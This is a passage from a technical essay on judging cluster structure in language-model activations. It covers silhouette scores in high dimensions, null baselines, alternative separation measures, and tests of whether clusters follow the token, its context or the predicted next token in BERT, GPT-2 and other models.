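$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + D^2/(2d)}}$$

With $D = 6$, only about one activation in 700 lies on the wrong side of the midpoint, and a plot along the line between the centres would show two clear peaks. The silhouette still depends heavily on how many directions contain noise.

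| Directions with equal noise | Silhouette of two clusters 6 standard deviations apart |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 768 | 0.011 |
| 4,096 | 0.002 |

In 768 dimensions, the cluster centres would have to be 68 standard deviations apart for the silhouette to reach 0.5. A low silhouette in this many dimensions therefore doesn't rule out clusters.

*How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality* (2022) describes the underlying effect, in which the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest approaches 1 in many kinds of data as the number of dimensions grows. *DCSI* (2023), which compares measures of cluster separation, found the same effect in simulations, where adding irrelevant dimensions made distances within and between clusters more alike. Rousseeuw had interpreted the extreme case, in which all distances are equal and every division scores 0, as a complete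 absence of clusters. But in 768 dimensions, distances can be nearly equal even when the clusters are far apart compared with their width.

The effect is weaker if a few underlying factors produce most of the variation. If a model has 4,096 coordinates but its activations vary mainly in 100 directions, the second row of the table describes it better than the last. IsoScore's count of directions in use gives a rough idea of which row applies.

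Projecting the activations onto fewer dimensions raises the score. The clusters with noise of length 3 score 0.94 instead of 0.10 when measured only along the line between their centres. But projection also raises the score of data without clusters. A single bell curve on a line, cut in half at its peak, scores about 0.55. Silhouette scores are therefore comparable only between divisions measured in the same number of dimensions.

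### Divisions that score too high or too low

A single distant point can produce an excellent score. Rousseeuw's example has seven identical points and an eighth far away. Putting the eighth in its own group gives a score of 0.88, and the score approaches 1 as the number of identical points increases.

Adding the point of length 3,000 to 999 points of the two-cluster cloud has the same effect. With $k = 2$, the division that isolates the distant point scores 0.998. With $k = 3$, the division into the distant point and the two real clusters scores only 0.42, so an analyst who chooses the division with the highest score misses the two real clusters. A few extreme first-token activations can cause the same mistake in a real sample. Rousseeuw advises looking at the scores of the separate groups as well as the average, which would reveal a group with only one member.

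The silhouette also can't compare one group with several. With $k = 1$ there is no other group, so $b$ is undefined, and choosing the $k$ with the highest score always gives at least two groups. Rousseeuw suggests considering something other than clustering if even the best score is small. That advice is less useful for activations, because real clusters in many dimensions can have small scores too.

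The shape of the groups matters because $a$ averages over all members of a group, including those at its far end. For example, if points form two parallel strips, each 10 units long and 1 unit apart, dividing them into the two strips scores about 0.07. Cutting both strips across the middle, where there is no gap, scores about 0.59. The wrong division may also score higher if activations lie along curves, as they do in GPT-2's position helix.

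Clusters with different spreads cause another error. Suppose two cluster centres are 2 apart in 768 dimensions, and one cluster has noise of length 1 while the other has noise of length 3. Each member of the tight cluster scores 0.62, but each member of the wide cluster scores −0.12, because it is 4.24 from the other members of its own cluster and only 3.74 from members of the tight one. The negative score suggests that the wide cluster's members belong in the tight cluster, although the two clusters don't overlap.

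The average then depends on how many activations each cluster has. With 900 in the tight cluster and 100 in the wide one, the average over all points is 0.55. Averaging within each cluster first, and then across the two, gives 0.25. Most studies report the average over all points, so a large group such as punctuation can hide poor scores in small ones.

### Cosine distance and the centroid shortcut

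Studies also calculate silhouettes from cosine distance. In the artificial cloud, the cosines of 0.91 and 0.73 become distances of 0.09 and 0.27, and the silhouette is 0.67 instead of 0.42. Nothing about the clusters has changed. For vectors of equal length, cosine distance behaves like squared Euclidean distance, which makes the ratio of $a$ to $b$ smaller. The two scores are then related approximately by

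$$s_{\text{cosine}} = 1 - (1 - s_{\text{Euclidean}})^2$$

When all activations have the same length, switching from Euclidean to cosine distance nearly doubles a low silhouette score, for instance from 0.10 to 0.18. When lengths differ, the two scores can disagree completely. For example, two groups that point in the same direction but differ in length may score well with Euclidean distance and 0 with cosine distance.

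Calculating an exact silhouette requires the distance between every pair of activations, about 50 million distances for a sample of 10,000. Rousseeuw mentions a quicker version that uses the distance from each activation to each group's average, or centroid. For the artificial cloud, these distances are 1 and $\sqrt{5}$, which gives a silhouette of 0.55 instead of 0.42.

The shortcut also gives small groups higher scores, because each activation pulls its own group's centroid towards itself. In a high-dimensional cloud without clusters, two random groups of ten score about 0 by the exact method but about 0.10 by the shortcut. The exact method also gives about 0.10 to the two real clusters with noise of length 3. A study should therefore state which version and which distance it used.

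### Building a null baseline

A silhouette score is hard to interpret without a null baseline, the score that the same procedure gives to data with no clusters or with meaningless labels. The right baseline depends on where the groups came from.

For groups known in advance, the analyst tests the silhouette score by randomly shuffling the labels among the activations, keeping the group sizes the same. The analyst repeats this a few hundred times and counts how often the shuffled labels score at least as well as the real ones. If a label applies to a whole text, as a language label usually does, the analyst should shuffle labels between texts, not between tokens, because treating tokens from one text as independent makes chance differences look significant.

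Shuffled labels can score below 0 when there are many small groups, because $b$ is the smallest of many averages and some of these are low by chance. In the noise-only cloud, 1,000 random groups of five would score about −0.03. Grouping the same activations by language may give a few large groups, while grouping them by meaning gives many small ones, so each silhouette needs its own baseline before the analyst compares them.

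Shuffling labels is a weak test for groups found by a clustering program. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) clustered features that language models produced while solving mathematics problems, in 40 combinations of model and problem source. The silhouettes ranged from 0.12 to 0.32. In all 40 cases, the k-means division scored higher than each of 200 random divisions with the same group sizes, so the $p$-value was 1/201. The paper says this rules out only random assignment. K-means would pass the same test on a single round cloud. In a large sample from such a cloud in 768 dimensions, cutting it in half gives a silhouette of about 0.0008, while shuffled labels score even closer to 0.

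A harder baseline for such groups is a Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance as the activations. The covariance describes how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together, so the artificial cloud is stretched in the same directions as the real one but has no gaps.

1. Set aside first tokens and other extremely long activations, then calculate the mean and covariance of the rest.
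2. Draw the same number of artificial activations from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance.
3. Treat them exactly like the real ones, with the same projection, distance, clustering program, number of restarts and choice of $k$.
4. Record the silhouette, and repeat from step 2 about 100 times.
5. Compare the real score with this set of scores.

For the artificial cloud with noise of length 1, the real division scores 0.42 and its Gaussian counterpart scores about 0.25. With noise of length 3, the scores are 0.10 and 0.06. With several thousand activations, the Gaussian scores would vary from one draw to the next by far less than this 0.04 difference, so even a score of 0.10 can be clear evidence against a single Gaussian cloud.

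A silhouette score higher than a Gaussian cloud's isn't yet evidence of a gap between clusters, because activations that lie along a curve, or that have an unusual number of extreme values, can also score higher. Plotting the activations along the line between two cluster centres helps to distinguish these cases.

The third baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. The analyst runs the same texts through it and repeats the whole analysis. Even in this network, occurrences of one token type start from the same embedding, so they may form groups without any training. If the trained model's silhouette is no higher than this network's, the groups may come from the input and the architecture.

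A baseline has to change whatever the score measures. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, looked for clusters among the image patches that most strongly activated each channel of an image network. They chose between two and five clusters by silhouette, then compared the score with scores from randomly rotated data. But rotation preserves every distance and cosine, so the same clusters have the same silhouette afterwards, and only differences between k-means runs could change the result. They also tested whether the clusters matched image labels, and there they shuffled the cluster assignments, which is a valid baseline.

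People's judgements of clusters need a baseline as well. In *Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models*, Miller and Alexander (2024) grouped 38,639 Twitter biographies by three methods and at random. When 39 reviewers judged whether a group's most common words fitted together, they rated even the random groups highly, so a group whose words seem to share a theme may be no better than a random one. Silhouettes generally correlated poorly with the reviewers' ratings, so a high silhouette doesn't guarantee that people will recognise a theme.

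### How recent studies interpret low scores

*Denoising Hierarchical Representations* reports silhouettes of 0.003 to 0.075 for token embeddings and describes them as expected in high-dimensional space. Its main experiment shows that clusters with such low scores can still be useful. Mathias Ollu and Nikos Komodakis trained a text generator to predict each token's cluster along with the token itself. With 16 clusters, the silhouettes were 0.050 and 0.057 on two text collections, and the clusters separated punctuation, function words and concrete nouns, among others. Predicting these clusters improved the generated text, while predicting randomly assigned ones did not. The clusters evidently contained information about the tokens, but this doesn't show that there were gaps between the clusters.

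Coda-Forno and colleagues give more weight to a small change. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, training in stages raised the silhouette of their extra vectors from −0.05 to 0.019 and accuracy from 11.2% to 31.5%. They acknowledge that the silhouette change is slim but call the move from negative to positive a qualitative shift. But random labels and groups with unequal spreads can both score below zero, so zero is not a natural threshold. Shuffling the position labels would show whether 0.019 is above chance.

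*Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) interprets silhouettes of −0.02 to 0.04 for answer choices as little or no separation, but the adjusted Rand index at the same layer was as high as 0.31. The silhouettes probably understate how much the activations already differ by answer.

### Other measures of separation and agreement

The Davies–Bouldin index compares the width of groups with the distance between their centres. As *Mixed Data Clustering Survey and Challenges* (2025) defines it, $r_i$ is the average distance from the members of group $i$ to their centre $c_i$. Each group is paired with whichever other group gives the highest ratio, and the index averages these ratios over the $k$ groups:

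$$\text{DB} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_{j \neq i} \frac{r_i + r_j}{\|c_i - c_j\|}$$

Lower values indicate better separation. The index is 1 for the artificial cloud and 3 for the version with noise of length 3. For two round clusters of equal width in many dimensions, it determines the silhouette:

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 2/\text{DB}^2}}$$

The token-embedding clusters with silhouettes of 0.050 and 0.057 had Davies–Bouldin values of 3.50 and 3.41. By this formula, those values correspond to silhouettes of 0.07 and 0.08. The Davies–Bouldin index therefore adds little to the silhouette for such clusters, and noise in many dimensions affects both measures in the same way.

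The two measures also agreed in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied the keys and queries in Llama-3-8B's attention heads. The model rotates these vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position. As texts grew longer, the silhouette of the rotated vectors fell and their Davies–Bouldin index rose. Both changes indicate that the keys and queries overlapped more.

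Nearest-neighbour purity is less sensitive to this problem. It is the share of an activation's nearest neighbours, say the ten nearest, that have the same label as the activation. In the artificial cloud with noise of length 3, squared distances are about 18 within clusters and 22 between them, and typically vary by only 0.65. Nearly all nearest neighbours therefore come from the same cluster, and the purity is close to 1 even though the silhouette is 0.10.

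| Measure | Question it answers | Value with noise of length 3 | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | Are activations closer on average to their own group than to the nearest other group? | 0.10 | Comparing divisions of the same activations, with a null baseline |
| Davies–Bouldin index | How wide are the groups compared with the distance between their centres? | 3.0 (lower is better) | Large samples with compact, round groups |
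| Nearest-neighbour purity | Do the closest activations have the same label? | Close to 1 | Known groups in many dimensions or with curved shapes |
| Adjusted Rand index | Do two divisions put the same activations together? | 1 if k-means finds both clusters | Comparing clusters with known labels or with another run |

Purity can be high even when there is no gap between clusters. If an analyst cuts one elongated cloud in half, only activations near the cut have neighbours with the other label. Similarly, *DCSI* simulated bell-shaped groups joined by a bridge of points. Neighbour-based measures gave most of them high separation scores, although a method that splits clusters at sparse regions would return one connected cluster.

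Purity also needs a baseline that reflects group size, because a group with 90% of the activations will supply about 90% of the neighbours by chance. The analyst should exclude neighbours from the same text, which may be close only because they share a context. In high-dimensional data, a few activations can be among the nearest neighbours of much of the sample. *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality* calls these points hubs and warns that they can make an analysis of nearest neighbours meaningless. Counting how often each activation appears as a neighbour shows whether a few hubs determine the result.

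The adjusted Rand index does not depend on distances between activations. If k-means divides the activations exactly by language, the index is 1 whether the groups are far apart or touching. The index can also be low when the activations form clear clusters by topic but the analyst compares them with languages. Before concluding that there are no clusters, the analyst should compare the same division with other labels, such as token type, position and source text.

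## Testing whether clusters follow the token or its context

A cluster of activations may contain occurrences of a single word, words from one kind of passage, or positions where the model predicts the same continuation. A high silhouette score does not distinguish these cases. The analyst has to compare the clusters with labels, and several labels can fit the same cluster to different degrees.

### One cloud, two labels

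In a two-dimensional example, four activations lie at (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). The token type sets the first coordinate and the context sets the second.

| Measure | Grouped by token | Grouped by context |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between group centres | 2 | 4 |
| Share of the variance | 20% | 80% |
| Silhouette | −0.19 | 0.53 |
| Nearest neighbour has the same label | Never | Always |

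When the activations are grouped by token, each is 4 away from the other member of its group and an average of 3.24 away from the members of the other group, so the silhouette is negative. When they are grouped by context, these distances are 2 and 4.24. K-means with two clusters would therefore group the activations by context. Yet a straight line separates the two tokens perfectly, so activations can encode the token even when the silhouette for token type is negative.

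The two silhouettes also depend on each other. If the context coordinate were ±1 instead of ±2, both would be 0.17. Moving it to ±2 lowers the token silhouette to −0.19, although the two tokens are as far apart as before. The silhouette for one label can therefore fall because the groups under another label have moved farther apart.

### Splitting the variance

The variance split avoids this problem if the analyst reports the amounts as well as the shares. Let $\bar{x}$ be the mean of all activations, $\bar{x}_w$ the mean for token type $w$, and $n_w$ its number of occurrences. Then

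$$\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2 = \sum_w n_w \|\bar{x}_w - \bar{x}\|^2 + \sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}_{w(i)}\|^2$$

where $w(i)$ is the type of occurrence $i$. The first term on the right measures differences between types, and the second measures variation among occurrences of the same type. Dividing the first by the total gives the token's share.

Small groups inflate this share. Even shuffled labels explain $(k-1)/(N-1)$ of the variance on average, where $k$ is the number of types and $N$ is the number of occurrences. With 1,000 types and five occurrences of each, that is 20%, the same as the real token effect in the example above.

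Common types can also dominate the split, because each type counts in proportion to its occurrences. The analyst should therefore repeat the calculation with the same number of occurrences of each type, as with clustering.

If token type explains a share $\eta$ of the variance, and there are many types whose means point in different directions, the silhouette is roughly $1 - \sqrt{1-\eta}$. A share of 20% gives 0.11, and 50% gives 0.29. The real silhouette is usually lower because it compares each occurrence with the nearest other type, which may be a near-synonym. For example, if token type explains half of the variance but every word has a near-synonym whose centre is a third of the usual distance away, the silhouette falls from 0.29 to about 0.05.

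Context is harder to use as a label because almost every context in ordinary text occurs only once. If the token is the only label, all the variance it does not explain counts as context, including random variation. Measuring context directly requires a label that recurs, such as topic, language or task. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) used sequences that each belonged to a known task. Task and current token together explained most of the variance late in a sequence. The unexplained variance shrank as the context grew longer and was smaller in later layers.

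Real labels also overlap more than the two axes of the example. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) divided each coordinate by its standard deviation to keep outlier coordinates from dominating, then split the activations into a part for the word's class, a part for the individual word and an interaction between them. The class direction carried almost none of the differences between individual words, but still 3.9 to 13 times as much as expected by chance. Deleting that direction would therefore also remove a little information about the word.

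### Cross-tables

A cross-table, which counts how many members of each cluster have each value of a label, gives more detail than a single score. The labels worth checking are token type, position in the text, part of speech, predicted next token and source document. Each count should be compared with the number expected by chance, which is the cluster's size multiplied by that value's share of the sample.

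One label can easily stand in for another. In this invented sample of 1,000 occurrences, cluster A seems to attract the word "however".

| Occurrences | In cluster A | In other clusters | Share in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| "However" at the start of a sentence | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| "However" elsewhere | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Other words at the start of a sentence | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Other words elsewhere | 30 | 570 | 5% |

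Cluster A contains 48% of the occurrences of "however" and 26% of the other words because "however" starts sentences more often. At the same position, "however" and other words are equally likely to be in cluster A. The same check works for any pair of labels if the sample contains enough occurrences of each combination.

A pattern in a cross-table should also reappear in new text. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) studied where a linear map can replace the feed-forward parts of GPT-2 Medium. In one layer, 221 token types seemed to need the full computation, based on at least ten occurrences of each. Of the 149 that also appeared in other Wikipedia articles, only 47 still met the criterion, and the correlation between the old and new values was 0.04. An apparent link between a cluster and certain words could also fail to hold in new text, although these token types were not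 clusters.

### Word types in BERT

The most direct test of the token label treats every word type as a cluster and scores it. In *What do you mean, BERT?*, Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019) did this for the last layer of BERT-large. They ran books from the Gutenberg collection, excluding the Bible and Shakespeare, through the model two sentences at a time and grouped the activations by word piece. To save computation, they measured distances to each type's average activation instead of to its individual occurrences.

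The mean silhouette score was 0.06 and the median was 0.08. The score was negative for 25.9% of occurrences, meaning that each was closer to another type's average than to its own type's. In 10% of types, every occurrence had a negative score.

On average, occurrences were still closer to their own type than to the nearest other type, with an effect size (Cohen's $d$) of −0.121. Cohen's $d$ measures a difference in standard deviations, so this difference is small compared with the variation between occurrences. Mickus and colleagues incorrectly interpret it as distances 12% shorter.

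Despite these low scores, the activations do contain information about the word. BERT-large has 1,024 dimensions, and the test compares each occurrence with the nearest of thousands of other word types. When the researchers averaged each word's activations and compared the averages by cosine, the results had a correlation of 0.705 with people's similarity ratings for 2,290 word pairs, compared with 0.669 for older static vectors. The centres of the word clouds therefore reflect similarity in meaning, even though the clouds overlap or nearly touch.

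In a sample of 10,000 occurrences, Mickus and colleagues also found that scores tended to be lower for more frequent words and for words with more Wiktionary definitions. Words with a single definition scored higher than the others ($d$ = 0.236), though many of their occurrences still had negative scores.

The effect of frequency may come partly from measuring distances to averages, which gives small groups higher scores. In a high-dimensional cloud with no clusters, a type with two occurrences would score about 0.29 and a type with a hundred would score about 0.005. Scores would then fall with frequency even if BERT treated all words alike. Using the same number of occurrences for every type would remove this bias.

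### Position that looks like meaning

BERT's design adds another source of variation unrelated to meaning. During training, BERT receives two sentences at once and adds one learned vector to every token of the first sentence and a different one to every token of the second. Because each layer adds its output to its input, part of these vectors can remain in the final activations. This would shift all tokens in the second sentence in the same direction relative to those in the first.

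Mickus and colleagues divided each word's occurrences into two halves by sentence. They calculated the mean squared distance from the occurrences in each half to that half's average and to the other half's average. They found the distance to the same half's average was always smaller, with an effect size of −0.527, which they call stronger than the effect of word type.

That comparison is biased, because a group's own average always minimises its mean squared distance. For the occurrences in one half, with average $\bar{x}_A$, and the other half's average $\bar{x}_B$,

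$$\text{distance to } \bar{x}_B = \text{distance to } \bar{x}_A + \|\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B\|^2$$

where both distances are mean squared distances. The last term is positive even for a random split. With ten occurrences in each half, chance alone makes it about a fifth of the word's variance. It also shrinks as a word becomes more frequent, which is the pattern that Mickus and colleagues found. A fair test would compare the split by sentence with many random splits of the same occurrences.

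Their comparison of sentence meanings provides better evidence. They added up the token vectors of each sentence and checked whether the cosines between sentences correlated with people's similarity ratings. On one benchmark the correlation was 0.48 when BERT read the two sentences separately and 0.36 when it read them as a pair. On another it fell from 0.59 to 0.37. The marker is a likely cause, but reading the sentences together also lets attention mix information between them, so the drop can't be attributed to the marker alone.

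GPT-2 does not mark sentences in this way, but its position vectors create a similar risk. If headlines always appear at the start of a sample's texts, a cluster of early positions will look like a cluster of headlines. The analyst can move a passage to different positions by placing unrelated text before it, then check whether its activations change cluster. The added text also changes the context, so it is better to repeat the test with several different openings.

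### Self-similarity and explained variance

Ethayarajh measured how much a word's vector varies with context, using self-similarity, the average cosine between the word's vectors in different sentences. Subtracting the average cosine between the vectors of random words adjusts for the cone. In BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, adjusted self-similarity generally fell from layer to layer, and in GPT-2's last layer it was close to 0.

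Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values, although they have few senses. Ethayarajh concluded that a word's activations vary more because of the variety of its contexts than because of the number of its meanings. This fits the low silhouette scores of frequent words in BERT-large.

The adjustment makes the token look weaker than it is when the cone is narrow. Suppose every activation consists of a shared mean of length 3, a token vector of length 1 and a context vector of length 1, all at right angles. Two occurrences of the same word have a cosine of 10/11, or 0.91, and two random words have a cosine of 9/11, or 0.82. The adjusted self-similarity is only 0.09, yet the token explains half of the variance around the mean. For activations of equal length and a balanced sample, dividing by the room left above the baseline recovers this share:

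$$\text{token's share} = \frac{\text{self-similarity} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

If random words have an average cosine similarity of 0.99, adjusted self-similarity cannot exceed 0.01, however strongly the activations depend on the token. The value near 0 in GPT-2's last layer is therefore poor evidence that activations there depend on context rather than the token.

Ethayarajh also tested whether words in the same sentence become alike, by averaging the cosine between each word and the sentence's mean vector and again subtracting the average cosine of random words. The result was above 0.20 in all but one layer of ELMo and BERT, and close to 0 in most layers of GPT-2. But each word is part of its sentence's mean, which raises the cosine. In a sentence of ten unrelated words with pairwise cosines of 0.3, each word has a cosine of 0.61 with the mean, so the adjusted value would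 be 0.31 even if context had no effect. GPT-2's very long first-token activation probably distorts its sentence means and lowers the cosine.

The strongest claim concerns maximum explainable variance. Ethayarajh stacked a word's activations as the rows of a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ and calculated

$$\text{MEV} = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

The best single direction accounted for, on average, less than 5% of the squared length of a word's activations in every layer of all three models, after subtracting the same quantity for random words. Ethayarajh concluded that a static vector would be a poor replacement for a word's activations, and that the models do not simply choose from a finite set of sense vectors.

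But the published values do not fit the formula. For activations of equal length, MEV cannot be lower than their average cosine. Even random words in GPT-2 had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, but the reported unadjusted MEV for layers 2 to 11 is about 30%. The calculation probably centred each word's activations first, as principal component analysis normally does.

In that case, MEV measures the shape of a word's cloud, not its size. If a word's vectors were almost identical and their small differences were spread evenly in all directions, its MEV would be near 0, even though a single static vector could replace them almost perfectly. Ethayarajh's benchmark results suggest that a word's vectors share useful information across contexts. Static vectors made from the first principal components in BERT's first layer scored 0.315 on the word-similarity test SimLex-999, compared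 with 0.194 for GloVe vectors.

A low MEV does not rule out sense clusters either. With equal noise in each of 768 dimensions, two equally common senses six standard deviations apart would hardly overlap, yet the direction between them would account for only 1.3% of the variance. Ethayarajh's results show that activations vary far too much to be copies of a few fixed vectors, but they could still be scattered around a few centres.

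### Word senses

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, found such centres. They collected 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a chosen word, took the word's activations from BERT-base and plotted them with UMAP. The plot for "die" had three well-separated groups, one for each of three meanings. Within one group, position varied with the number of people dying.

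UMAP can exaggerate gaps, so the researchers added a numerical test. They averaged the activations for each sense in a labelled training set, then assigned every new occurrence to the nearest average among its word's senses. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71.1. Always choosing the most common sense scored 64.8, so most of that score can be reached without using the activations. The remaining 6.3 points show that context moves a word's activation towards the right sense, but they don't show a gap between senses.

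Coenen and colleagues then trained a linear map to bring occurrences of the same sense together. With 128 dimensions, accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 69.6% for a random map of the same size. With 16 dimensions, accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 61.0% for a random map. Sense information fits in a fairly small space, but the good accuracy of random maps suggests that it is not confined to a few special directions.

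According to *BERT Has Uncommon Sense* (2021), Wiedemann and colleagues assigned each occurrence of a word the most common sense among its nearest neighbours and set new records on two standard tests. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) cites that work as evidence of distinct sense clusters, but nearest neighbours can share a sense even when two senses merge into each other.

*Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) grouped BERT-large activations with Ward's method and found more clusters than the words have traditional senses. For "newspaper", uses meaning the organisation were clearly separate from uses meaning the physical object, while uses meaning the content were split between the two groups. Either a continuous range of uses with two dense ends or several small clusters would produce this result.

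*Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022) compared BERT's last-layer activations for the same word in two phrases with the same meaning. The activations were very similar, and the word's number of dictionary senses made little difference. The activations of words with many senses therefore seem to vary more in ordinary text because the contexts differ, not because BERT represents those words less consistently.

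The sense results and the low word-type silhouettes come from different comparisons. A sense test holds the token constant by comparing occurrences of one word, while the silhouettes of Mickus and colleagues compare each word with the closest other word in the whole vocabulary. A word's occurrences can therefore separate clearly by sense and still overlap with those of a near-synonym.

### Contexts that end in the same token

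Newer experiments hold the token constant in larger models. Mudarisov and colleagues chose 50 frequent tokens and, for each token, 40 contexts that end in it, each from a different document. This gave 2,000 contexts for each of their six models. For each context, they took the final-layer activations of the 39 other contexts that end in the same token and of 39 contexts that end in different tokens. After each layer, they counted how many activations in each set were closer to the context's last-token activation at that layer than its own final-layer activation was.

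If the last token had no influence, contexts that shared it would be closer no more often than others. After the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 36.4% of the same-token alternatives were closer by cosine, compared with 5.8% of the different-token ones. In Gemma-7B, the figures were 25.3% and 5.9%. Token identity therefore strongly affects early activations.

In all six models, from the first layer on, a context's activation was still closer to its own final activation than, on average, to the final activations of other contexts with the same token. The token cannot explain this, because all these contexts share it. But the final activation is a sum that includes the first-layer activation, so some of the closeness follows from the architecture and does not show that the model has already finished processing the context.

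Mudarisov and colleagues also removed the component along the token's embedding. The preference for the context's own final activation remained at the first layer of every model when measured by cosine. When measured by Euclidean distance, it first appeared at layer 2 in Mistral-7B, layer 5 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and layer 13 in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing a single direction does not remove all information about the token, because the first layer may already have copied some of it into other directions.

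The same difficulty affects Balogh's split in GPT-2 Medium. Balogh subtracted each token's embedding from the feed-forward input and called the remainder the contextual contribution. The embedding's length stayed at about 3.1, while the remainder's grew from 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23. The cosine between the two vectors was about −0.35, which Balogh takes as a sign that context overwrites the token.

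The remainder contains everything the layers have added, including what they computed from the token alone, so its length does not measure how much came from context. The negative cosine is also weak evidence. Balogh used vectors taken after layer normalisation, which rescales the sum, so subtracting the original embedding no longer undoes its addition. Subtracting an unrelated vector of length 3.1 from one of length 9.1 would give a remainder with a cosine of about −0.32 to the subtracted vector. In the late layers, little of the input lies along the original embedding, but information about the token may remain in other directions.

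### The input token and the predicted token

In a GPT-style model, the activation at a position helps to predict the next token. A cluster that contains "of", "in" and "on" may therefore group prepositions, or it may group positions where the model predicts "the". To distinguish these, the analyst needs cases where the same input token leads to different predictions, and cases where different input tokens lead to the same prediction.

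BERT allows a cleaner test because a mask can hide the input word. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou, Le and colleagues, 2020) used 50 occurrences of each of the 80 most frequent words in a news collection, and measured how many word groups a linear classifier could separate per dimension. When the word was visible, separability was highest at the input and fell in later layers. It rose with depth when a mask replaced the word and the label was the hidden word.

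An analyst who found word groups in BERT's last layer without noting whether the words were visible could therefore misjudge how the groups arose. Mamou and colleagues found a similar reversal for parts of speech, but they measured linear separation, which is possible without compact clusters, as the four-point example shows.

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) split the variance by next token, using activations near the output of 14 GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models and at least 50 occurrences of each next token. In every model except GPT-2 XL, 79% to 91% of the variance was among positions followed by the same token. Differences between broad categories of tokens accounted for 4.3% to 12%, and differences between tokens in the same category for 4% to 13%. Shuffled labels would explain at most about 2% with groups of this size.

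The label was the token that came next in the text, which is not always the one the model predicted. The word "bank" may be almost certain after one passage and unlikely after another, and the activations should differ between the two. The large variation within each group is therefore compatible with activations that closely follow the model's prediction.

Mudarisov and colleagues grouped final activations by the model's top prediction instead. In all six models, activations that shared a top prediction were closer to one another on average than to the rest, by both cosine and Euclidean distance. Cosine distance between final activations also correlated with the difference between their full predictions, at 0.25 to 0.63. These averages show an association with the prediction, but not gaps between groups.

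### Language and meaning

In translated text, the same meaning appears in every language, a crossed design that ordinary text lacks. *LASA* ran the same queries in several languages through multilingual models and calculated silhouette scores at each layer, grouping activations first by language and then by meaning. The score by language was high in early and late layers and low in the middle, while the score by meaning showed the opposite pattern.

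In each of the seven models tested, the meaning silhouette exceeded the language silhouette by the most at a layer between 44% and 68% of the model's depth. This was layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 42 of 64 in Qwen3-32B. Replacing the GPT-4o translations with those of two other systems did not meaningfully shift this layer in Llama.

The two curves are not independent evidence. As in the four-point example, larger differences in meaning would lower the language silhouette even if the languages stayed just as far apart. The middle layers may therefore keep all their information about language. Splitting the variance into language, meaning and their interaction would show which components change.

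The two silhouettes also have different null baselines because the meaning groups are much smaller. A baseline difference that was the same in every layer would change where the curves cross, but not which layer has the largest gap. The location of the largest gap is therefore more reliable than the claim that meaning outweighs language there.

Attention keys, the vectors that determine how much attention each position receives, also cluster by topic or role. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (Kobayashi, Yamaguchi and Tokui, 2026) used spherical k-means to group the keys of long prompts in Qwen3.5 models into clusters of about 2,048 tokens. In one cluster, the keys closest to the centre belonged to words about habitats, ecosystems and biodiversity from widely separated passages, while keys further out came from passages about Arabic numerals and croissants.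 Another cluster contained keys for the leading digits of different identifiers.

Kobayashi and colleagues set the average cluster size in advance to make attention faster, so these groups are not evidence of gaps. Each key is also a projection that keeps only part of a residual-stream activation, and the researchers clustered keys separately for each layer and group of attention heads. The full activations at the same positions could still group by token.

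## Comparing clusters across layers and with untrained networks

Clusters that match a token type or a topic may have little to do with what the model learned. Attention adds a weighted average of vectors from other positions to each activation, and averages over mostly the same tokens are similar even if the model's weights are random. Feed-forward layers can also make activations more similar. A random layer with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, turns two inputs at right angles into outputs with an expected cosine of about 0.32. Running the same analysis on an untrained network shows how much structure appears without learning.

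### Tokens as points on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, worked out what attention does when it acts alone. They treat the tokens of one text as points moving over a sphere, with depth in the network as time. The sphere stands for normalisation, which gives all activations the same length. In the simplest version, the query, key and value matrices are all the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Token $i$ then moves according to

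$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_i\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j\Big), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_k e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_k}$$

Each token moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens, with attention weights $a_{ij}$ that are largest for the nearest tokens. A larger $\beta$ concentrates attention on similar tokens. $P_i$ removes the part of the average that points along $x_i$, so the token changes direction but keeps its length.

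This motion always raises a quantity that Geshkovski and colleagues call the interaction energy:

$$E = \frac{1}{2\beta n^2}\sum_{i,j} e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i Z_i \left\|\frac{dx_i}{dt}\right\|^2 \ge 0$$

With $\beta = 1$ and many tokens, the energy is about 0.5 if the tokens are all at right angles to each other, 0.77 if they form two equal clusters at opposite points, and 1.36 if they coincide. In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement ends with all tokens at one point, whatever the value of $\beta$.

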